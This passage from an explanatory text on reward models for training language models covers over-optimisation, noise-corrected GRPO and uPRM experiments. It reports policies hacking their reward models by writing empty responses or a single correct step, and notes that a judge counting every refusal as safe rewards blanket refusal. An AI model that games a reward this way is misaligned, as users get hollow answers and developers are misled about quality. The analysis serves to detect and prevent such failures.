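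A developer who measures a policy's safety should also test it on ordinary requests, to see whether it has become less useful. In the SelectiveRM experiments, every test request was meant to draw out a harmful reply, and the judge was instructed to count any refusal as safe, so a policy that refused everything would have had a perfect score.

### Errors that optimisation finds

A fixed test set shows how often the reward model is wrong on typical answers. But training moves the policy towards whatever answers score highest, including those that score highly by mistake. If the reward keeps rising while true quality falls, the policy is over-optimising the reward model. This is also called reward hacking, especially when the policy exploits an obvious flaw.

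Suppose one answer in 1,000 has some odd feature that the reward model badly overrates. A test with 500 pairs contains about one such answer. Best-of-8 selection has one among its candidates on only 0.8% of questions, so the feature barely affects its results. The reinforcement learning runs in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* sampled eight responses to each of 64 prompts per iteration for 532 iterations, or about 272,000 responses in all. At a rate of one in 1,000, roughly 270 of them would have the feature, and rewarding each one would make the feature more common in later responses.

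In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured over-optimisation by using a large reward model in place of human labellers. They trained smaller reward models on its labels and used those models to train policies. As a policy moved away from its starting point, its score from the large model rose and then fell, while its score from the small model kept rising. Larger reward models and more training data reduced over-optimisation.

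Short training runs can miss this decline. Pan and colleagues trained their policies for only 20 steps to prevent over-optimisation. Their results therefore show that a cleaner reward model improves policies early in training, but not whether it delays the decline.

### How much random reward error training tolerates

Random errors are easier for a policy to cope with, because there is nothing to exploit. Let ρ⁺ be the probability that a wrong answer receives a reward of 1, and ρ⁻ the probability that a right one receives 0. If r is the true reward, the average observed reward is

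ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻)r.

Right answers still earn more on average as long as the two rates, ρ⁺ and ρ⁻, sum to less than 1, but their advantage shrinks to 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻ times its true size. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that training then still improves on the starting policy but settles at a lower accuracy. They also trained two small models on the school math problems in GSM8K, randomly flipping some of the rewards. The table gives final accuracy in per cent, with and without their correction.

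| ρ⁺, ρ⁻ | Advantage left | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen, corrected | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1.0 | 74.3 | – | 65.7 | – |
| 0.05, 0.15 | 0.8 | 71.1 | 71.8 | 60.1 | 70.6 |
| 0.1, 0.2 | 0.7 | 69.4 | 71.2 | 59.8 | 71.0 |
| 0.2, 0.3 | 0.5 | 65.9 | 70.6 | 53.0 | 68.5 |
| 0.3, 0.4 | 0.3 | 62.2 | 68.3 | 50.2 | 54.7 |
| 0.4, 0.5 | 0.1 | 48.4 | 56.3 | 35.0 | 38.5 |

Without correction, the models lost 8 and 13 points when half the advantage remained, and 26 and 31 points when a tenth remained. Larger models may tolerate more noise. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (2025), Lv and colleagues flipped 40% of the rewards for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which leaves an advantage of 0.2. The model reached 72% on mathematics, compared with 75% with correct rewards.

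Some of this tolerance may be specific to Qwen models. Shao, Li and colleagues reported in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21 points, compared with 29 for correct rewards. Models from other families gained little or nothing. If a policy improves even when the reward carries no information, its improvement under noisy rewards is weak evidence of how much noise the training can tolerate. A test of noise tolerance should therefore include other model families and a run with random rewards.

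### Noise-corrected GRPO

The correction in the table is the recovered label from the section on loss functions, applied to rewards during policy training. It replaces each observed reward r̃ with

(r̃ − ρ⁺) / (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻).

On average, the result equals the true reward.

The correction has no effect in standard GRPO, which subtracts the average reward of the answers to a question and divides by their standard deviation. Together, these steps cancel any shift or rescaling of the rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore used Dr.GRPO, a variant that leaves out the division. For standard GRPO, they replaced the divisor with an estimate of the spread the rewards would have without noise. With Qwen3-0.6B at ρ⁺ = 0.2 and ρ⁻ = 0.1, accuracy was 75.7% without correction, 75.4% with corrected rewards alone, and 77.9% with both corrected rewards and the new divisor. Training on noise-free rewards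 gave 78.4%.

In Dr.GRPO, subtracting the average still cancels ρ⁺ in the numerator. With a single pair of error rates for all questions, as in these experiments, the correction only multiplies every advantage by the same constant, 1/(1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻), so a developer could get the same update by raising the learning rate and lowering the KL penalty β. This probably explains why the corrected Llama model reached 71.0% at rates of 0.1 and 0.2, well above the 65.7% it reached with noise-free rewards. The researchers suggest that the correction acts as regularisation. A simpler explanation is that the original learning rate was too low or β was too high for this model, in which case tuning β might have helped just as much.

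The same doubt applies to the results with real reward models, where the correction helped in every case. With AceMath's rewards, the Llama model's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 52.5% to 59.2%. The other three combinations with Dr.GRPO gained 2.3 to 4.5 points, and the gains on programming problems were 1.5 and 0.1 points.

The correction also assumes that errors are independent each time an answer is scored, so a wrong answer that is rewarded once will usually not be rewarded the next time. A trained reward model violates this assumption because it gives the same answer the same score every time. A policy can therefore learn to repeat an answer that the reward model overrates, and rescaling the rewards does not prevent this.

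### A reward model trained without labels

The experiments in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* show such fixed errors in practice. The paper's method, uPRM, trains a process reward model without step labels or correct final answers. An ordinary language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, reads a solution with a plus or minus sign after each step. The score for "the first error is in step j" is the sum of the log-probabilities the model gives to a plus after each step before j and a minus after step j.

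For example, suppose the model gives the plus sign probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.8 after the three steps of a solution. An error in step 2 scores log 0.9 + log 0.7 = −0.46. No error scores −1.53, an error in step 1 scores −2.30, and one in step 3 scores −2.92, so an error in step 2 is the most plausible case.

The method scores about 13 solutions in one sequence, so the signs chosen for earlier solutions serve as examples for later ones. It then trains the reward model to propose error positions with a high joint score. A sequence can also score well when every solution gets the same verdict, so the method penalizes sequences in which more than about three quarters of the solutions are marked either wrong from the first step or free of errors. The labels in effect come from an AI judge, but joint scoring improves on that judge, which averages about 37 on ProcessBench when it scores solutions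 one at a time.

The researchers compared uPRM with a supervised model trained from the same base model on the same PRM800K solutions, but with human labels. They trained three Qwen2.5 policies against each model, running each combination three times with different random seeds.

| Policy | Supervised reward model | uPRM |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Collapsed within 50 iterations | No hacking in 532 iterations |
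| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Collapsed after several hundred iterations | No hacking in 532 iterations |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Collapsed at about iteration 30 | Hacked at about iteration 100 |

When policies trained against the supervised model collapsed, they wrote empty or nearly empty responses, which the model gave a reward of about 0.65. Training against it had worked well until then. In its last checkpoint before collapsing, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy scored 74.7% on MATH-500, slightly above the 73.5% that uPRM's policy reached at the end of training.

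Qwen2.5-7B exploited uPRM in a milder way. It wrote one correct opening step, such as splitting an absolute-value equation into its two cases, and then stopped. Such responses received rewards between 0.94 and 0.99. The reward model scored the step correctly, but training used roughly the lowest step score as the reward for the whole response, so there was no penalty for leaving a solution unfinished. Adding a final-answer check on 10% of the questions did not reliably delay reward hacking with either reward model.

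To explain the difference, the researchers trained another model with the supervised procedure but on labels that uPRM had produced. Policies trained against this model did not write empty responses, although Qwen2.5-7B learned to put a whole solution into one long step. The researchers conclude that the labels, more than the training procedure, determine how a policy hacks the reward. It is unclear which property of the human labels led the reward model to score empty responses highly. One possibility is that the opening steps in PRM800K are seldom wrong, so a model can learn to approve almost anything at the start of a solution.

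Collapse was easy to see in these runs because the reward and the KL distance jumped while responses became much shorter. A policy that slowly learns to write friendlier refund answers with wrong deadlines would not cause these sudden changes. The rail company could catch that problem by having staff check a sample of the policy's newest answers every few hundred steps and comparing their verdicts with the reward.
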